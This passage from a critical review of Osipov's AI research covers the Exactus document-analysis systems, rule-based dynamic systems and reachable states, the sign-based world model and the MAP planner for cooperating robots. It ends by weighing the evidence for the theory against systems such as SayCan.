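The group went on to build more specialised systems, mainly for scientific and technical documents. *Exactus Expert* (Tikhomirov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2012) presented a system for searching and analysing scientific publications. Its other developers included Artem Shelmanov and Ilya Sochenkov, who worked out the indexing methods that made searches fast enough. An English paper on the same system, also called *Exactus Expert* (Smirnoff, Osipov and Sochenkov), lists functions such as finding similar documents, extracting definitions and results, detecting new directions in research and automatically assessing the quality of a paper.

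According to Smirnov, the system assesses a paper's quality by checking whether it has the required sections, such as an introduction and a list of references, and by picking out the terms it defines and the results it reports. This is useful to an editor with hundreds of submissions, but the system cannot establish whether the results are correct.

Semantic features also helped less in information extraction than in question answering. In one test on scientific texts, the best combination of classifiers had an F1 score of 56.8% using only short sequences of words. Adding syntax, roles and context rules raised it to 57.6%, a difference far smaller than the variation between test runs.

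Exactus Like searches for plagiarism by comparing the structure of sentences as well as their words, so it can find copied passages even when someone has changed the word order, substituted synonyms or split a sentence in two. Exactus Patent applies much the same functions as Exactus Expert to patents, and TextAppliance combines all these systems in one product. TextAppliance's customers have included the Russian State Library, the Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Federal Institute of Industrial Property. Smirnov argues convincingly that most research on semantic analysis never gets beyond experiments.

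Osipov's former students have since combined the networks with embeddings of words, paragraphs and whole texts. Григорьев and colleagues report uses in classifying patents, analysing legal documents and finding plagiarism across languages. The networks are particularly well suited to detecting plagiarism across languages because a translated sentence may share no words with the original but can keep the same roles and relations. Embeddings help to match the words that fill those roles.

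## Models of systems that act

The networks in Osipov's medical and search systems mostly described the state of things. A program that controls something also needs a model of how things change and what its own actions will do. Osipov worked on this problem from the 1990s until his death, at first with rules and later with ideas from psychology.

### Dynamic intelligent systems

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, usually describes a system with numbers and an equation such as

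d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the present state (an aircraft's height and speed, for instance), *u* is the setting of the controls, and *f* gives the rate at which the state changes. An engineer who knows *f* can work out which settings will bring the aircraft to the right height. Nobody can write down *f* for a patient or a fishery, although a specialist can often roughly predict what will happen next.

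Osipov kept control theory's questions but replaced its equations with rules and its numbers with logical or linguistic variables. He defined this class of systems in *Rule-based dynamic systems* (2008). A logical variable records whether a fact is true, such as whether a valve is open. A linguistic variable has a word as its value, so a distance might be "small" or "large". According to Григорьев and colleagues, the rules can come from experience or from experts.

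The English version of the paper, Osipov (2010), in *Intelligent dynamic systems*, cites control theorists such as Yakov Tsypkin and Rudolf Kalman alongside STRIPS, an American planning program from 1971. Osipov's rules have much the same form as the actions in STRIPS:

rule = (*C*, *A*, *D*)

*C* is the set of facts that must hold before the rule applies, *A* is the set of facts the rule adds, and *D* is the set it deletes. All other facts stay the same, so the expert does not have to state, for example, that opening a valve does not change the colour of the tank.

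#### Which states can the system reach?

A state is attainable if some sequence of rules leads to it from the starting state. Osipov presented a paper on attainable sets at the European AI conference in Berlin in 2000. In 2002–2003 he published a two-part paper with A. N. Vinogradov and L. Y. Zhilyakova on knowledge representation, the basic algorithms and the simulation of purposeful behaviour.

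The following illustration is not Osipov's. A program tracks three facts about a spacecraft: whether it is waiting near a station, whether it is aligned with the docking port, and whether it is docked. The program has two rules.

| Rule | Condition (*C*) | Adds (*A*) | Deletes (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | waiting | aligned | nothing |
| Dock | waiting, aligned | docked | waiting |

Three facts that can each be true or false give eight possible states. If the ship starts in {waiting}, the first rule takes it to {waiting, aligned} and the second to {aligned, docked}. No rule applies after that, so the ship can be in only three of the eight states. It can never be docked without being aligned, and once docked it can't leave the station because there is no rule for undocking.

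Such gaps are easy to miss in a knowledge base with hundreds of rules. In *Dynamics in integrated knowledge-based systems*, Osipov (1998) introduced two kinds of completeness for a knowledge base, deductive and causal, and related them to controllability, which is roughly whether a controller can bring the system to a desired state. The paper also dealt with "state closure", which broadly means adding whatever follows from the known facts before working out the next change. For example, if the ship is 20 metres from the station, the program might first infer that the ship is near and then choose a manoeuvre.

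This kind of reasoning is only as reliable as its rules. A program can prove that {aligned, docked} is attainable under its two rules, but if the expert was wrong about when it is safe to dock, the proof does not show that the ship can dock safely.

#### MIRACLE and spacecraft docking

One use of MIRACLE, Osipov's toolkit for such systems, was to control the orbital manoeuvres of the "active" ship in docking, the one that moves towards the station.

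Spacecraft docking is an odd way to demonstrate a method meant for systems without exact equations, since the equations of orbital motion are well known. Rules would have been more useful for decisions the equations don't settle, such as when to abandon an approach or how to interpret a strange sensor reading. Григорьев and colleagues do not say which decisions the system made, which spacecraft it was for or whether it ever flew, so it is hard to tell how strongly the docking work supports the theory.

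### The four parts of a sign

A rule-based system can use the label "near" in its rules, but it cannot recognise that anything is near unless somebody connects the label to a sensor. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Osipov approached it through applied semiotics, the study of signs that he had taken up with Dmitry Pospelov. They presented a paper on knowledge in semiotic models at a workshop in Bratislava in 1997.

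Osipov developed the idea into the sign-based world model in the 2010s with three main collaborators. Alexander Panov wrote his thesis on how the elements of such a model form, and later headed the MIPT laboratory, according to CAICS's *Aleksandr I. Panov* (2020). The other two, Yulia Kuznetsova and the psychologist Natalia Chudova, wrote together on how an artificial agent might represent itself.

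Osipov, Panov and Chudova described the structure of a sign in a two-part paper, "Behavior control as a function of consciousness" (2014 and 2015). They tried to write mathematical models of abilities that psychologists associate with consciousness, such as planning and setting goals, which is a more modest aim than the title suggests. Osipov and all three collaborators published a 264-page monograph on the theory in 2018. dblp also lists a 2015 paper by Osipov, "Signs-Based vs. Symbolic Models", so he evidently saw signs as an alternative to the ordinary symbols of AI.

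Each sign has four parts. For a robot that delivers parcels, the sign for an umbrella might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | the word that the group uses | "umbrella" |
| Image | a way to recognise the thing | a handle, a shaft and a canopy |
| Significance | its role in activities that the whole group knows | holding it open over something keeps off the rain |
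| Personal meaning | its role in this agent's own activities | "I can hold an umbrella, but I cannot open one" |

In *Psychologically inspired planning method for smart relocation task*, Panov and Yakovlev (2016) represent the image as one or more tables of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a feature and each column for a moment, and a 1 means that the feature must appear at that moment. One table for the umbrella might require the handle first and then the canopy, and another might describe the folded umbrella.

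The features are links to other signs or to sensor data, so signs form three networks, one for images, one for significances and one for personal meanings. This connects the theory with Osipov's earlier heterogeneous semantic networks, with signs now serving as the objects in the network.

#### What came from Leontiev and Frege

The Soviet psychologist Alexei Leontiev divided human behaviour into levels. A motive drives an activity, which consists of actions with goals, and each action consists of operations that a person performs automatically. Somebody who wants to stay healthy might put up an umbrella, working the catch without thinking. Panov and Yakovlev use the same levels, with planned actions at the top and automatic operations such as path-finding below. They also allow an operation to become a planned action, as when the catch jams and the person has to think about it.

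Leontiev also distinguished what a thing means to a society from what it means to one person. The last two parts of the sign clearly resemble these two kinds of meaning.

Osipov drew more loosely on the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege separated what an expression refers to from its sense, the way the expression presents that thing. "My umbrella" and "the umbrella on the 8.15 train" might refer to the same object without the owner realising it. Григорьев and colleagues name Frege as the main source from semiotics but do not say which of his ideas Osipov used. It was probably this separation of a name from the different things people call its meaning. However, Frege thought that many people could share a sense, so it is not much like a personal meaning. Russian can use *smysl* for both, which may have made Frege and Leontiev seem closer than they were.

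### How an agent makes a plan

The 2014 and 2015 papers described how signs could support planning. The most detailed procedures and tests are in two 2016 papers that Panov and Konstantin Yakovlev, both former students, wrote without Osipov as a co-author. Their algorithm, MAP, is named after the letters they use for significance (*m*), personal meaning (*a*) and image (*p*).

Suppose the delivery robot has to keep a parcel dry in the rain. MAP would go through these steps:

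1. **M-step.** The program searches the significances for actions whose results match the goal. It finds that holding an open umbrella over something keeps it dry.
2. **A-step.** It looks for a version of the action that this robot can perform, and uses past experience to choose between versions. The robot can hold an umbrella, so the action is possible.
3. **P-step.** It collects the conditions for the action, such as having an open umbrella in its hand, and treats them as the next situation to achieve.

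The program repeats the steps until everything it needs is already true at the start. It therefore works backwards from the goal. (Panov and Yakovlev call the process "forward" at one point, but their rule for stopping only makes sense if it runs backwards.)

In the next round, the robot needs an open umbrella but cannot open one. The M-step finds the right action, but the A-step fails. The robot could then ask somebody else to open it, and Panov and Yakovlev use this possibility to make robots cooperate.

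#### Two robots and an obstacle

*Behavior and path planning for the coalition of cognitive robots* (Panov and Yakovlev, 2016) describes two robots that must both reach the same area of a flat map. An obstacle blocks the first robot, and only the second robot can destroy it. An ordinary path-finding program would report that the first robot has no path.

The first robot plans to move to the goal and calls its path-finder, which fails and returns the position of the obstacle. The robot adds the obstacle to its description of the situation and makes removing it a new goal. Its M-step finds the action "destroy". Its A-step finds no version of the action that the robot can perform, so it sends the second robot a message with the obstacle's position and the action required. The second robot cannot complete its own task until the first one arrives, so it adds the request to its goals and destroys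 the obstacle. Both can then reach the area.

Separating significance from personal meaning lets the first robot represent what "destroy" achieves even though it cannot perform the action itself. It can then request the action without information about how the second robot will carry it out.

But this was a worked example on paper. Panov and Yakovlev used no physical robots and reported no running times or success rates for the pair. They argued that ordinary planners are unsuitable for cooperation and mentioned MA-PDDL, a planning language for several agents, but did not compare their method with a planner that uses it. A simple list of what each robot can do might have worked just as well for this example.

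#### What Panov and Yakovlev measured

The other 2016 paper, which involves only one agent, reports the measurements. The first test used Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which a program must rearrange blocks into a given order. Panov and Yakovlev compared MAP with planners that used two standard search methods, A\* and W\*, without signs. All the planners produced plans of the same length, but MAP was much slower because it first had to build its network of signs. They expected this extra time to matter less on harder problems, but they did not test a harder planning problem.

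The second test covered only the path-finder. They used 500-by-500-cell city maps from OpenStreetMap, put the start and the goal more than 400 cells apart, and blocked the goal in five ways. The program first used a fast search method to establish that there was no path, which took 30–77 milliseconds. It then searched all the accessible space with A\*, which took 279–650 milliseconds, and identified the obstacle in another 5–8 milliseconds.

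The whole process took 602 milliseconds on average, compared with 6.3 milliseconds to find a path on the same maps without the blockage. That delay is probably acceptable for a robot that would otherwise be stuck. This result doesn't show whether signs are useful, though, since any planner could use a path-finder that reports what is in the way.

### Later work by Osipov and his former students

Gleb Kiselyov extended the work on cooperative planning, publishing MultiMAP, an algorithm for assigning roles to agents, with Panov in 2018. His FRC CSC RAS staff page, *Gleb Kiselyov*, lists Osipov as his thesis supervisor, but the 2020 thesis summary lists Askhat Diveev, who may have taken over because Osipov had died. In *Intelligent Behavior Planning System for a Coalition of Robotic Agents*, Kiselyov brought the theory closer to working robots than the 2016 papers had, adapting the model to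 a mobile robot platform and running several experiments in which agents planned joint movements and the handling of objects.

Osipov's last paper on the subject, *Rational behaviour planning of cognitive semiotic agent in dynamic environment* (Osipov and Panov, 2020; English version 2021), was published after he died. In it, he and Panov proposed a general architecture that combined planning with learning. Learning had been one of the main gaps in 2016, when Panov and Yakovlev listed it as future work.

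#### Language models as a source of significance

In 2022 Panov, Alexey Kovalev and Anfisa Chuganskaya proposed using large language models to approximate the significance of a sign. Kovalev and Panov also published a paper that year on using such models in robots and other agents that act in an environment.

The two ideas complement each other well. Somebody has to tell the delivery robot what umbrellas and thousands of other objects are for. A language model is trained on text by a huge number of people, so it already contains much of this shared knowledge. It does not automatically contain information about whether this particular robot can open an umbrella or has a hand free. The robot still needs something like a personal meaning for that, and an image to recognise the umbrella.

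#### Imitation, 2026

Chuganskaya, Kovalev and Panov applied the model to relations between people and robots in a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that robots should learn partly by imitation instead of relying only on words. For example, a robot could watch somebody open an umbrella and copy the chain of actions. They also argue, from research on children and animals, that imitation encourages a positive attitude between people and robots.

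The paper divides the world model into emotional, behavioural and semantic components but does not explain how these correspond to the four parts of a sign. It reports no new experiment. It describes a study by Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella in which a Pepper robot spoke its thoughts aloud while laying a table, but that study drew on Lev Vygotsky's idea of inner speech, not on Osipov's signs.

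### Was the theory ahead of its time?

Grigoriev and colleagues write that the theory was in many ways ahead of its time, and that its concepts will now make it possible to combine language models, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and control theory. Panov, Chudova and Yakovlev are among the eight authors, so they are partly judging their own work.

SayCan, which researchers at Google built in 2022, gives the claim some support. In it, a language model suggested useful steps and a separate system estimated whether the robot could carry them out. This is close to the division between significance and personal meaning that Osipov, Panov and Chudova published in 2014. But SayCan's designers arrived at it through reinforcement learning, without a theory of signs. Many other researchers had also tried to link symbols to perception or to base agents on human psychology. The 2016 papers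 discuss older systems with similar aims, such as SOAR and Clarion.

His former students' other work on planning also counts against the stronger claim that agents need signs. Григорьев and colleagues describe a good deal of research on how robots can avoid moving obstacles or one another, with uses in automated warehouses and at junctions for driverless cars. Panov and Yakovlev contributed to this research, which uses search algorithms and, more recently, combines them with machine learning. The biography does not mention signs when describing this work.

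The Blocks World test is the only direct comparison in these papers between the sign-based model and planners without signs, and the model was slower and produced no shorter plans. Blocks World has no people, no ambiguous objects and no need to cooperate, so it was a poor test of the model's advantages. A better test would give two programs the same robot and language model. One program would represent significance and personal meaning separately, while the other would have a plain list of what the robot can do. If the first did not complete more tasks, there would be little practical reason to use signs.
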